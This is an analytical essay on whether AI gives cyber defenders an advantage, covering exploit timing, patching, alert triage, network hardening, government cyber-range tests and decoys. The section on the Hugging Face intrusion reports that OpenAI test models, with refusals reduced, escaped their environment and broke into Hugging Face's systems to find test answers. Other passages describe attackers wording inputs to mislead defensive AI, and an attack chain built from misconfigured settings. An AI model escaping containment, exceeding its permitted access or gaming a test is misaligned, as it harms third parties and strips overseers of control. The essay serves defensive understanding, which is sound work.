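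PHP2Shell is a recent test, and its results are mixed. The flaws affected a language that Ezra and Zhang say runs 70% of websites, and details leaked before the patch. Arghire reported mass activity soon after the fixes came out, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* is more cautious. The two reports may describe different things, since scanning for vulnerable servers is much easier than taking them over. The security company OffSeq runs decoy servers that record attacks. Its *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) counted attempts from only nine internet addresses in the first 48 hours, the earliest about 16 hours before the patch. The decoys are few and cannot be broken into, so they can't show how many real servers were taken over.

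### What a negative time to exploit means

Security companies often sum up the race in one number, the average time from a flaw's disclosure to its first use in an attack. Ezra and Zhang give the figures from Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm:

| Period | Average days from disclosure to attack |
|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 63 |
| 2020–21 | 44 |
| 2021–22 | 32 |
| 2023 | 5 |
| 2024 | −1 |
| 2025 | −7 |

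A negative number means that attacks came before disclosure on average. Zero-days pull the average down a long way, so the last row doesn't mean that users are now always a week too late. Suppose attackers use nine flaws ten days after disclosure, and a tenth in secret for 160 days before anyone reports it. The average is −7 days, but a user who installs every fix within a week would be in time for nine of the ten.

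The average also excludes flaws that attackers haven't yet used. By Google's count, these make up more than 99% of the flaws disclosed in 2026, and users have so far had time to install fixes for them. If the average groups flaws by year of disclosure, it can also make attackers look faster in recent years than they were, because flaws that take years to be used are still missing. For example, a flaw disclosed in 2025 and first used in 2028 isn't in the data yet.

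AI is not the obvious cause of the decline, either. Ezra and Zhang point out that the average went negative before AI agents could do this work. Professional attackers, mostly states and ransomware gangs, were already breaking into devices at the edge of company networks before patches existed. AI's effect would be easier to see in the time from patch to attack for n-days alone, together with the share of all flaws that attackers use within a month.

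Figures for the time to patch are harder still to summarise. Ezra and Zhang combine data from Verizon, Qualys, Edgescan and others, and advise reading the result as a range because it mixes several measures from different populations. The choice of measure can matter a great deal. Suppose an organisation only ever patches 60 of its 100 machines, 30 of them within 30 days. The median time to patch, counting only patched machines, is 30 days, but 70 machines are still exposed on day 30.

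WannaCry, a self-spreading attack from 2017, shows how long some computers can go without a available fix. It disrupted 81 of England's 236 hospital trusts, 59 days after Microsoft had patched the flaw it used. At the patching pace in the worked example, fewer than 2% of computers would still have been exposed by then.

### Shortening the gap

The most direct way to get fixes installed sooner is to update software automatically instead of waiting for users to do it. Automatic updates suit browsers and phones, where the maker can test on a few common systems and the user loses little if something goes wrong. Makers also try to hide the details of flaws from attackers while the updates spread. Braun and Kerschbaumer explain that Mozilla ordinarily keeps its bug reports private for several months after a fix, until most users have the new version. But GLM 5.3 could pick out the security fixes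 without those reports, so this secrecy probably delays attackers less than it used to.

Mozilla also moved Firefox to a faster release cycle in September 2026, and both Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week. To roughly estimate the effect, suppose that fixes enter the public code at random times and always ship in the next release. If releases come every R days and attackers need T days to build an exploit, they have a working exploit before the release for a fraction 1 − T/R of fixes.

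| | Exploit takes 2 days | Exploit takes 12 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Release every 4 weeks | 93% | 98% |
| Release every week | 71% | 93% |
| Release every 2 days | 0% | 75% |

Moving from monthly to weekly releases cuts the average time attackers have to use an exploit from about two weeks to a few days. The benefit is limited, however, because an exploit that takes two days to develop can still be finished before the next release. The six releases that GLM 5.3 defeated were already about a week apart.

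Ament and colleagues therefore recommend keeping security fixes private until they are ready to ship, which in the calculation is equivalent to cutting the wait to zero. Keeping fixes private is easier for a company with its own update system than for the Linux kernel, which reaches most users through distributors. Fewer outsiders review private fixes, which matters when so many plausible patches turn out to be wrong. Ament and colleagues also suggest not fixing several flaws at once if an attacker could combine them. That is hard to reconcile with repairing 423 security bugs in a month, as Mozilla did in April.

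Hosted services avoid most of the problem. A maker that runs its own software can change the code on its servers and announce the fix afterwards or not at all. Google notes that cloud providers often repair flaws found by AI without requesting a public CVE number. Outsiders then get no notice of the flaw and have no old and new versions to compare. Nobody has to be persuaded to update either, so makers that run their own software have the strongest structural advantage in fixing flaws before attackers use them. BeyondTrust's cloud customers benefited from this. But a hosted service built on PHP still needs PHP's fixes as urgently as everyone else does.

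Operators who can't update at once may be able to use a temporary blocking rule, called a virtual patch, which makes a filter in front of the server reject requests that look like the attack. Large content delivery networks, which carry traffic for many websites, can apply one rule for all their customers within hours, without changing the customers' software. Madhavapeddy suggests that open-source projects need something similar. But a rule recognises particular forms of an attack, and attackers can look for others. OffSeq saw two forms of PHP2Shell in the first two days, so a rule written for one could have missed the other. A public rule can also give attackers a hint about the flaw, since it describes what it blocks.

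### Devices that cannot be updated

A lot of equipment never gets the fix. The maker may have gone out of business or ended support, or the device may have no way to receive new software. OffSeq lists PHP versions from 5.4 onward as affected by PHP2Shell. The PHP project released fixed versions of the four newest branches and source-code fixes for three older ones. Anyone on a still older version had to upgrade, which can break their website, or protect the server another way.

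In the worked example, a device that never updates is exposed whether the exploit takes 30 days or one, so faster exploits change little for it. The danger comes from cheaper attacks. Ezra and Zhang argue that many small organisations with old equipment were "too small to target" because scouting a network, adapting an exploit to an unusual set-up and getting paid all took skilled people, whose time was worth spending only on a valuable victim. As AI lowers the cost of each step, a neglected controller in a small business becomes worth attacking. Their example is a series of attacks in autumn 2026 on supermarket refrigeration systems, whose controllers no longer received updates and had weaknesses that had been public for months.

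Ezra and Zhang don't expect AI-run attacks to bring down the internet or the power grid. Security experts had a similar fear in 2003, when Metasploit, a free toolkit of ready-made exploits, seemed likely to let any amateur launch attacks. It did less harm than they feared because somebody still had to write each exploit, choose a target and run the attack. AI agents are beginning to do those jobs, so Ezra and Zhang think a better precedent is WannaCry, which used a government exploit that had leaked and become freely available. After earlier scares, Microsoft could also fix much of the world's software by itself, but today's exposed systems come from thousands of makers and include millions of installations that nobody supports.

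Defenders who can't replace such devices can isolate them, as Schneier and Raghavan advise. A hospital might let an old scanner connect only to the computer that stores its images, so that an attacker first has to get into the hospital's network by some other route.

### When an update does the damage

If exploits take only hours to develop, operators have less time to install fixes. Ezra and Zhang quote Amazon's security chief, CJ Moses, who wrote that a promise to patch within seven or 30 days "assumes a delay that no longer exists". But installing every update immediately is also risky, because updates can break things. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers.

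An operator can compare the two risks. Suppose a hospital tests each update for three days before installing it. The delay is worthwhile if

(chance that the update breaks something) × (cost of the outage) > (chance of an attack in those three days) × (cost of the attack)

For a typical flaw, the right-hand side of the inequality is small. Attackers use about one in 431 such flaws anywhere in the world, and the chance that they use a given one against this hospital in these three days is lower still. The inequality reverses for an internet-facing system that criminals are already attacking, where even a day of testing may be too long. A single deadline for all patches is therefore too slow for systems under attack and needlessly risky for typical flaws.

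It is hard to tell which flaws attackers will use on the day a patch arrives. Google rated 75 of the 141 flaws that attackers used in 2026 as high risk. A hospital that rushed only the patches for high-risk flaws would have moved quickly on about half of the flaws attackers used, and perhaps fewer, since Google may have raised some ratings after the attacks began.

Software makers can limit the harm from a bad update by releasing it in stages. They might send it to 1% of users, watch for crashes, and widen the release if nothing goes wrong. Meanwhile, the other 99% stay exposed, and attackers can get a copy of the update to study. When exploits took weeks to develop, a delay of a few days added almost no risk. If an exploit takes only 12 hours, the stages have to be so short that the next one may begin before a slow-developing fault shows up.

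## Seeing attacks in private security data

An operator that hasn't installed a fix may still catch an intruder before the intruder does much harm. Computers and networks can keep records of logins, running programs and traffic, which security staff call telemetry. These records are the basis of another claimed advantage:

1. Operators can record what happens on their own systems, and security providers can pool the records of many customers.
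2. Attackers cannot see most of these records.
3. AI turns more records into better detection of attacks.
4. Defenders therefore gain something from AI that attackers with the same model do not.

Lohn supports the first premise but adds that defenders can't watch everything, because there are too many computers and programs. They can still choose to watch almost anything, and they don't need to hide their scans, whereas an intruder who scans the same network risks being noticed. Large organisations already have staff who watch around the clock. Smaller ones don't, and Lohn expects AI that can reliably investigate alerts to help them substantially.

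### Three uses for the records

A security provider can train a detector on past telemetry to distinguish attacks from ordinary activity. This practice is much older than today's language models. CNAS notes that defenders first looked for exact matches with known malicious programs, but that by 2018 up to 94% of newly discovered ones could change their own code and still do the same harm. Detectors therefore had to learn more general patterns. Pooled data helps most with this, since a single hospital sees few real attacks.

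An operator can also give a model the records during an investigation. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes this at a large university's security centre. When an alert comes in, the model checks whether the outside address involved is known to be malicious, finds which of the university's computers contacted it, and works out whose computer that is. Each lookup depends on the result of the one before. The model needs the university's own records for this, but nobody has to train it on other organisations' data.

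A provider that recognises an attack in one network can write a rule for detecting it and send that rule to all its other customers, who benefit without seeing the first victim's records. Antivirus companies have worked this way for decades, so AI's main contribution would be to find more attacks and pass on the rules faster.

### One attack in a million events

Suppose an organisation records 10 million events a day, of which 10 are malicious. Its detector catches 99% of the malicious events and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. Each day it produces about 10 true alerts and 10,000 false alarms, so an analyst who opens an alert at random has about one chance in a thousand of finding an attack.

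The detector does badly because harmless events outnumber malicious ones by a million to one. Raising its catch rate from 99% to 100% would catch one more malicious event every ten days, while halving its false-alarm rate would spare analysts 5,000 alerts a day. Analysts were familiar with this problem before language models arrived. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of the field, cites a 2022 study of analysts' views titled *99% False Positives*.

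Now suppose an AI model triages the alerts and removes 99% of the false alarms. About 100 false alarms remain beside the 10 true alerts, so roughly one alert in eleven is real. If each alert takes ten minutes to check, checking them all would have taken nearly 1,700 hours a day before triage, more than most organisations could staff. After triage it takes about 18.

This assumes that the model never discards a real alert and that it can recognise 99% of false alarms. Begimher, Leo and colleagues (2026), in *SIR-Bench*, tested an investigation agent built by their employer, Amazon, on 794 simulated cases based on past incidents. It recognised 97.1% of the real attacks but dismissed only 73.4% of the false alarms. (The paper's separate results for each type of attack imply about 69%.)

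| | True alerts per day | False alarms per day | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 10 | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| With triage that removes 99% of false alarms | 10 | 100 | 1 in 11 |
| With triage at the rates Amazon reported | 9.6 | 2,660 | 1 in 278 |

The last row may be too pessimistic, because Begimher and colleagues designed their false alarms to look suspicious, and many everyday ones are probably easier to dismiss. Four independent checks of each alert at Amazon's rates would remove 99.5% of the false alarms but also 11% of the real ones. Repeated checks by the same model aren't independent, so they would help less.

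Human analysts are not much better at this. Begimher and colleagues estimate from operational data that experienced analysts recognise 85% to 90% of real attacks and dismiss 70% to 80% of false alarms. The analysts did not work on the same cases, so this is a loose comparison.

The example also judges each event separately, although the ten malicious events may well belong to one attack. Suppose the organisation has 10,000 computers and its false alarms fall on them at random, about one per computer each day. Some computer would get ten false alarms in one day only about once every two and a half years, so an attack that set off ten alerts on one computer would stand out. Real false alarms are less evenly spread, since one badly configured program can set off hundreds, and a patient attacker can spread the work over many computers and weeks. But linking alerts can improve detection far more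 than judging each one slightly better, and it requires records from the whole network.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 an intruder got into part of the internal systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, AI agents carried out the attack from beginning to end. The agents entered through the system that processes datasets, collected credentials and spread to several groups of internal computers over a weekend.

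The company was already using language models to triage its telemetry, and it credits them with revealing the attack. The connection between several signals exposed the intruder. Staff fixed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials.

Hugging Face also used its own AI agents to find out what the intruder had done. The agents analyzed a log of more than 17,000 actions, reconstructed the sequence of events, listed the credentials the intruder had touched and separated real damage from decoys. The company says this took hours instead of the usual days.

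The team had first tried commercial models hosted by other companies. The analysis required sending them many real attack commands, and the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, and ran it on its own computers, which also kept the attack data, and the credentials in it, inside the company. Hugging Face now advises other defenders to have such a model ready in advance.

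At that point Hugging Face didn't know whose model had attacked it. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that the attack came from a combination of its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable pre-release model. OpenAI had reduced the models' usual refusals to test how well they could exploit vulnerabilities. The models had escaped from the test environment to look for the test answers on Hugging Face. A week later OpenAI described the pre-release model as an internal research prototype that it had never planned to release. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's August review identified this prototype as the main driver of the intrusion. An outside investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood Research found that roughly 700 agents had taken part, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident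 Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026).

The reconstruction is good evidence that records can make up for a weaker model. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, relays an assessment that GLM-5.2 was about as good as GPT-5.5, which would put it behind both models that OpenAI named. GLM-5.2 could still work out what those models had done because Hugging Face had logged their actions.

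However, much of that log came from outside Hugging Face's own telemetry. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the company's later technical report, which covers about 17,600 actions. Hugging Face recovered logs from an outside computer that the agents used as a base and matched them with records from its own platform. Most victims will not get the attacker's logs.

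Detection was also slower than the first announcement might suggest. The recovered actions run from 9 to 13 July, and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face* puts the time inside the company's systems at about two and a half days. By the end, the agents had reached five datasets that appear to contain material related to the tests. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) explains that several security tools produced signals, but nobody connected them or gave them a high enough priority while the attack was under way. Hugging Face had the records and the AI in place before the attack, but the alarm did not reach the right person quickly enough. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a member of staff within minutes on any day of the week.

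The agents also left many traces for the defenders to notice. Most of the agents' 17,600 actions failed, and a more careful intruder would have left fewer traces.

### What trials and field studies have measured

The best controlled evidence comes from Microsoft, which sells the product it tested. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) randomly assigned 167 professional analysts to sort suspicious emails with or without the help of an AI agent. Microsoft employees had reported the emails, about 12% of which were malicious. By Bono's calculation, analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute.

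That figure assumes the agent closes all the emails it considers harmless, so analysts never see those emails. About 83% of the gain came from this shorter queue, and the rest from the agent's verdicts and explanations. The agent also made no mistakes on the 93 emails in the sample. In a more pessimistic scenario, where a fifth of the emails were malicious and the agent missed a fifth of those, the gain was 3.1 times.

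Bono also planted some wrong verdicts to see whether analysts would notice them. When the agent called a malicious email harmless, analysts who saw its verdict missed the threat 46% of the time, compared with 17% for analysts working without AI. When it called a harmless email malicious, analysts who saw the verdict were no more likely to make the same mistake than those working without AI.

The trial's results give some reason to doubt Bono's conclusion that analysts add little by reviewing emails the agent considers harmless. If the agent flags 80% of malicious emails and analysts confirm 88% of those, together they catch about 70%. If analysts also review the emails the agent didn't flag and catch 54% of the malicious ones, the total rises to about 81%. Analysts working without AI caught 79%. The difference between 70% and 79% wasn't statistically significant, but a company that lets the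 agent close emails by itself may miss some attacks in exchange for saving a great deal of time.

Banstola and colleagues provide independent evidence from live security work. Two of the researchers spent 14 months as analysts in the university's security centre, which employed 10 to 20 students at a time, and built an AI assistant based on the work they saw. Analysts spent much of each shift copying information between systems and only a small part of it deciding whether an attack was real. The assistant gathered the evidence and drafted a report, and the analyst made the decision.

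Other experienced analysts could use the assistant during the last four months. The heaviest users saved an estimated 30% to 50% of the time spent on each case. This was not a controlled experiment, because analysts chose when to use the assistant, and the savings are based on their own estimates of how long the work took without it. Analysts reused its output in more than 90% of their final reports, but that doesn't show its conclusions were right. Most alerts at such a centre are harmless, so an assistant that always found nothing wrong would usually be correct.

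A full investigation also requires more than a fast, correct verdict. Amazon's agent recognised 97.1% of attacks but found only 42% of the additional facts that experts expected a thorough investigation to uncover. An operator that learns of an intrusion but misses one stolen password may lock the intruder out only briefly.

Benchmarks of deeper investigation give mixed results and soon become outdated. *ExCyTIn-Bench* (2025) tested how well models could answer questions using 57 tables of security logs, and the best scored 0.606, but models have improved a great deal since. In *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026), scores on laboratory attacks ranged from zero to perfect depending on the task and the model. Some tests may also be too easy. *OrgForge-IT* (2026) criticises an earlier suite for relying largely on multiple-choice questions, which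 do not require the model to find evidence in raw records.

### Records that nobody kept

A model can find an attack only if the organisation has kept records of it. Lohn points out that organisations usually cut their logs down to an amount that people can manage, which discards data that might have been useful. Amazon's agent dismissed 83% of false alarms about misconfigured systems but only 48% of those about malicious files. Begimher and colleagues attribute the lower rate to thin records of what happens inside individual machines. Companies also delete old records. If a company keeps logs for 30 days and then finds an intruder who arrived 60 days ago, it will have no logs from the first month of the intrusion for a model to search.

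AI gives operators a reason to keep more logs, since a model can read those that no person has time for. The cost of reading them may become the new limit. CNAS warns that defenders may not be able to afford the strongest models across all their systems, while an attacker can concentrate the same models on one part. If a strong model cost a tenth of a cent per event, reading 10 million events a day would cost $10,000. Using it to investigate only the 10,000 daily alerts from a cheap detector, at ten cents each, would cost $1,000. Most operators would choose the cheaper option, but then the strong model would not check for attacks that the detector missed.

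### Intruders who look like employees

An intruder who logs in with an employee's password can leave much the same records as the employee. Lohn notes that there are mathematical limits to what any detector can find, however clever it is. If 100 legitimate logins have exactly the same recorded time, place and device type as the intruder's, no model can pick out the intruder from those details alone. The defender needs another record that differs, such as what the person did after logging in, or a change to the network that makes intruders easier to see.

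Golden Gate Institute observes that defenders use records of normal activity to find what is unusual, and that attackers who obtain those records can use them to blend in. The second premise, that attackers cannot see the data, is therefore much stronger for attackers outside the network than for those who have already broken in.

Some attackers may even know a network better than its owner. Lohn quotes Rob Joyce, then head of the US National Security Agency's offensive hacking team, as telling defenders in 2016 that they know the technology they intended to use, whereas "We know the technologies that are actually in use in that network." Joyce's team put in the time to study its targets. AI could let less patient attackers do the same, but it could also help owners list what they have, which they can do openly.

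### Misleading the AI

Attackers write some of what a defender's AI reads. An intruder chooses the text of an email, the names of files and often the content of logged requests, and can try to word them so that a language model mistakes the attack for routine maintenance. Lohn warns that attackers can make AI models miss things or detect things that aren't there, and that more advanced models have historically been harder to secure against this.

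Attackers may also be able to rehearse their attacks. If a detector is sold publicly or runs on an open-weight model, an attacker can get a copy and adjust the attack until the copy classifies it as harmless. The operator's private records still help, because the attacker doesn't know what other data the real system will compare the activity with.

The available tests mostly leave this problem out. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, for example, doesn't cover attacks designed to evade language models. Bono's planted errors suggest that an attacker who fools the AI into calling a threat harmless also makes the human analyst more likely to miss it. Operators can limit the damage by restricting what the AI can do. The university's assistant can only read records, so an attacker who misleads it can't use it to shut down a server. But if it calls a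 real attack harmless, the analyst may still close the case.

### Limits on sharing

Pooling is most valuable when one attacker goes after many organisations in turn. Suppose a provider protects 100 customers, and each has a 10% chance of noticing a new attack. On their own, about 90 would miss it. If the provider warns everyone after the first detection, the attacker gets past nine customers on average before the tenth notices, and the other 90 receive a rule in time. Lohn adds that attackers help providers by spying on one another, because the security software on their own computers is then often exposed to new techniques early.

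The benefit disappears if the attacker reaches everyone at once. The attack on PaperCut servers in August reached 11 organisations in 26 seconds, far too quickly for a provider to recognise the attack and then write and check a rule. Skipping the check is dangerous, because a bad rule can block legitimate activity at every customer. Golden Gate Institute imagines an AI system that works well for ten months and then mistakes a retailer's Cyber Monday rush for an attack.

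Privacy limits what a provider can collect. Telemetry shows who logged in, when, and what they opened, and in a hospital that can reveal something about patients. Banstola and colleagues ran their model inside the university to keep people's identities and the network's layout from leaving it. A rule that describes an attack reveals much less than the records behind it, so organisations can share discoveries more freely than data for training detectors. Providers also have a commercial reason not to share data, since a large collection of attack records is part of what they sell. Two hospitals with different providers may therefore learn about the same attack at different times.

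The Hugging Face case shows how slow two organisations can be to connect their records, even when both want to. OpenAI had evidence that its agents had escaped, and Hugging Face had evidence of a break-in by an unknown model. According to Willison (2026), *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, the connection was made on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face publicly announced the intrusion. OpenAI had found some stolen credentials in its own investigation and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it already had, and OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same attack.

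## Controlling the network being attacked

Noticing an intruder helps only if the operator can get in the intruder's way. It can often do so without changing any software, because it decides how its systems fit together. A hospital may not be able to rewrite its scanner's program, but it can choose which computers the scanner may contact. This power to arrange the ground that attackers have to cross is the defender's home-field advantage, and the case that AI increases it goes like this:

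1. Operators decide what is connected on their networks, who may do what, how fast risky actions can happen, and where to put decoys.
2. An intruder has to work within those arrangements.
3. AI makes it cheaper to arrange a network well, and to rearrange it during an attack.
4. Operators therefore gain something from AI that attackers with the same model do not.

Lohn compares a defender's control of its network to an army's freedom to dig trenches and build walls. He thinks this control may matter even more in computing, where the whole terrain is artificial.

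### What AI could add

Many intrusions depend on settings rather than flaws in code. In August 2026 CISA published results from two red-team tests, in which its staff attacked organisations with their consent. IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026) describes how the team took over one of the organisations, a government services body. A web application still had its default passwords, which let the team send email from an internal address and trick people at four workstations. The network allowed ordinary users to register new computers, and its certificate service let any user request a certificate in someone else's name. Together, those two settings gave the team control of the Windows domain, which manages accounts and permissions across the organisation.

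The organisation could have changed every one of those settings. Each looks minor alone, so an AI model that reads the whole configuration and searches for chains of such settings could be very useful. An operator can run this search with full access and then fix whatever it finds.

AI could also find permissions that nobody needs. Suppose all 2,000 accounts in a hospital can open the image archive, so any stolen password gives an intruder access to it. If the hospital limits access to the 50 accounts that need it, an intruder who steals four passwords at random has about a 10% chance of getting one that opens the archive. People rarely remove unneeded permissions because they would first have to work out what each account is for.

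Operators can also slow down dangerous actions. Lohn suggests holding large file transfers, or the mass encryption that ransomware relies on, until a person approves them. An AI model could reduce the interruptions by letting obviously routine cases through. During an attack, it could isolate a machine within seconds, so that intruders lose their foothold just when they want to use it. Lohn notes that some of these changes can be prepared in advance and triggered just as fast without AI, though a prepared plan adapts less well to unexpected events.

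Small organisations have the most to gain. Lohn argues that if expert-level AI became widely available, they could configure their networks as well as large companies do. They might even become harder targets than large companies, since they have fewer systems to attack. Attackers would then have to rely more on zero-days, and their success would depend on how many undiscovered flaws remained.

Better configuration would also address current attacks. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen many more AI-assisted attacks since September. According to the agency, these attacks exploited no new weaknesses.

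### Five barriers

Suppose an intruder has to get past five independent barriers and has a 50% chance at each. The chance of passing all five is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If AI raises the chance at each barrier to 90%, the chance of passing all five rises to 0.9⁵, or about 59%. The chance at each barrier less than doubles, but the overall chance becomes about 19 times higher. In the same way, a defender who makes every barrier moderately better reduces the intruder's overall chance by a much larger factor than the chance at each barrier.

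Real barriers are not independent. Suppose one intruder in five finds an administrator's password that opens all five barriers, and the others face the original 50% chance at each barrier. About 22% of intruders get through. Adding five more barriers that the same password opens lowers this only to 20%, whereas with independent barriers it would have cut the rate from 3% to 0.1%. The operator would therefore gain more from using separate passwords than from buying another security product.

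Intruders can also try again. What matters then is whether a failure gets them shut out for good:

| Chance that a failed attempt ends the attack for good | Eventual success, 50% at each barrier | Eventual success, 90% at each barrier |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 24% | 94% |
| 50% | 6% | 74% |

The table assumes that an intruder who fails at a barrier has to start again from outside. With a 50% chance of passing each of five barriers, such an intruder needs on average 62 tries at individual barriers to get through them all, compared with ten for an intruder who can keep retrying the same barrier. Barriers therefore protect much better when someone is there to remove intruders.

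### The Zero Energy tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, to test how far AI models can get without human help. An earlier range, The Last Ones, imitates a small, weakly defended company and has a route planted for models to find. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of the model completed the range in six runs out of ten, up from three. The newer version also solved Cooling Tower, a simulation of an industrial control system, in three runs out of ten.

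AISI then built a much harder range. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) describes a network with stronger security and no planted route. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) cites the technical report's description of separate domains for corporate work, management, and research. Administrators had a dedicated workstation for sensitive tasks, computers signed or encrypted their internal traffic, and each machine ran automated protection software. The security company SpecterOps helped build the range, and the NCSC helped review its design.

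Each model started on a computer connected to the network but had no login details. Its goal was to recover the hash (a scrambled form of the password) for the main administrator account in the research domain. The hash would give it control of that domain's Windows systems.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes in completed runs | None | 11 of 11 | 12 of 12 |
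| Median time to succeed | – | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | – | $429 | $168 |

Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both successful models did original security research, forming hypotheses about the hardened services, testing them, and building their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

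Several conditions helped the models. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make them refuse such work. No person or AI system was watching for attacks or responding to them. The machines lacked recent patches, and AISI had turned off some Windows protections that didn't work well in the simulation, including Credential Guard, which makes stored credentials harder to steal. The builders had also misconfigured the router, which let the models disguise their traffic as coming from inside the network and reach protected services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that AISI compares this to starting with a foothold already in place.

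The results are strong evidence that good design and automated protection aren't enough against a patient model that starts inside the network. In terms of the five barriers, nobody was there to send the models back to the beginning, and they had many hours to retry. The tests provide little evidence about breaking in from outside and none about staying hidden. The range was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems, real users or ageing equipment, which gave the models fewer ways in but also less to search through.

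The router mistake suggests a limit to the home-field advantage. Experts spent five months on a small network that they controlled completely, and it still differed from what they intended. A hospital with thousands of devices, bought over twenty years, will have many more such mistakes.

### When somebody responds

Whether a model could do the same on a watched network depends partly on how well it avoids detection. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills, gave the model 100% on simulated network attacks but only 52% on evasion, about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol. If an intruder had to evade detection five separate times at that rate, only about 4% of intrusions would go unnoticed. This comparison is loose, since evading detection in a test exercise is not the same as evading a real detector.

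Irregular also saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, which seems to conflict with AISI's result for the same model. The two organizations may define "hardened" differently. AISI's successful runs with that model were also very long, typically almost two days.

Good defenders can act much faster than two days. CISA's red team used the same methods against both organisations in its August tests. At one, staff noticed the first malicious program and isolated each affected machine within 20 minutes, one of them in two. Staff at the other took no action, and the testers searched the security team's emails to find out whether they had been spotted. That organisation learned of the break-in only when CISA told it, according to Paganini (2026) in *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs*.

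After the stronger team stopped the intrusion, CISA's testers continued from an assumed breach, starting again with a foothold inside the network, according to eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure*. They then took over the whole domain there too. Isolating machines quickly had delayed the testers, but the network was still easy to cross. A real attacker might have come back by another route and found the same weaknesses.

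### Running large models beside the data

Defenders can put powerful computers inside their own network and connect them directly to the systems they protect. Lohn argues that this lets defenders run larger AI models than intruders can. A defender can easily scan a gigabyte of software for flaws or signs of tampering. An intruder scanning the same gigabyte has to use the victim's computers, which may slow down noticeably, or send the data to a larger model elsewhere, which the defender may detect. Intruders may therefore be limited to small models, or to a large one that receives little of the network's data.

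Lohn limits the argument to work done on systems the defender controls. Attackers can search open-source software for flaws, or build an exploit from a published patch, on their own computers with the largest models they can afford. He adds that a smaller model may be enough for the attacker because the two sides' jobs, such as hiding a program on a computer and finding it, are not equally hard.

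The limit on intruders may also be weaker than it appears, because an attacker can run the large model outside the network and send in only its commands. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. At roughly four characters per token, that is about 290 megabytes in 15 hours. Even if all of that text crossed the network's boundary, the traffic would average around five kilobytes a second, far less than a video call. The agents that broke into Hugging Face likewise worked from a computer outside the company.

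Even a small amount of traffic can reveal an intruder if it goes to an unusual address. But the defender's local computers seem most useful for jobs that need a lot of data at once, such as comparing the behaviour of every machine on the network. They matter less when an intruder can work by running a command, reading a few lines of output, and choosing the next command.

### Decoys for AI attackers

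A decoy is a fake server, file or password that no legitimate user has a reason to touch. Anyone who touches it is probably an intruder, and will waste time on it. Decoys work against human attackers. *Rouxii (2026)* describes an earlier study of 130 professional red-teamers, in which those told there might be decoys made less progress, even when they couldn't tell which systems were fake.

AI agents have also fallen for decoys. In *Perry (2025)*, an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet stole data in two of ten trials on a network without decoys and in none of 30 trials with them. With so few successes, the difference could be luck. Stronger evidence is that about 90% of the agent's commands went to the decoys. However, Claude 3.7 Sonnet is far weaker than the models that solved Zero Energy.

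Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, separated the effect of decoys from that of ordinary repairs. An AI agent, a small model with 4 billion parameters, tried to steal records from a simulated service that leaked its access key on a debugging page. The agent had 20 sessions in each of three set-ups.

| Set-up | Records stolen | Attacker cut off |
|---|---|---|
| The page leaks the real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
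| The page is closed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| The page offers a fake key, and using it triggers a block | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Ghifiardi concludes that fixing the real weakness prevented the thefts, while the decoy added detection. This is right for the experiment, but that weakness was the agent's only realistic way to reach the records, so fixing it left no thefts for a decoy to prevent. In a real network with several unknown weaknesses, cutting off an attacker who falls for the decoy might prevent a theft by another route.

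A decoy's position also seems to matter. In an exploratory test, Ghifiardi left the real leak open and put decoys beside it. A somewhat larger model took the real key, stole the records in six requests, and never looked at a decoy. There were only two such sessions, but the behaviour makes sense because an agent that has found a working route has no need to explore.

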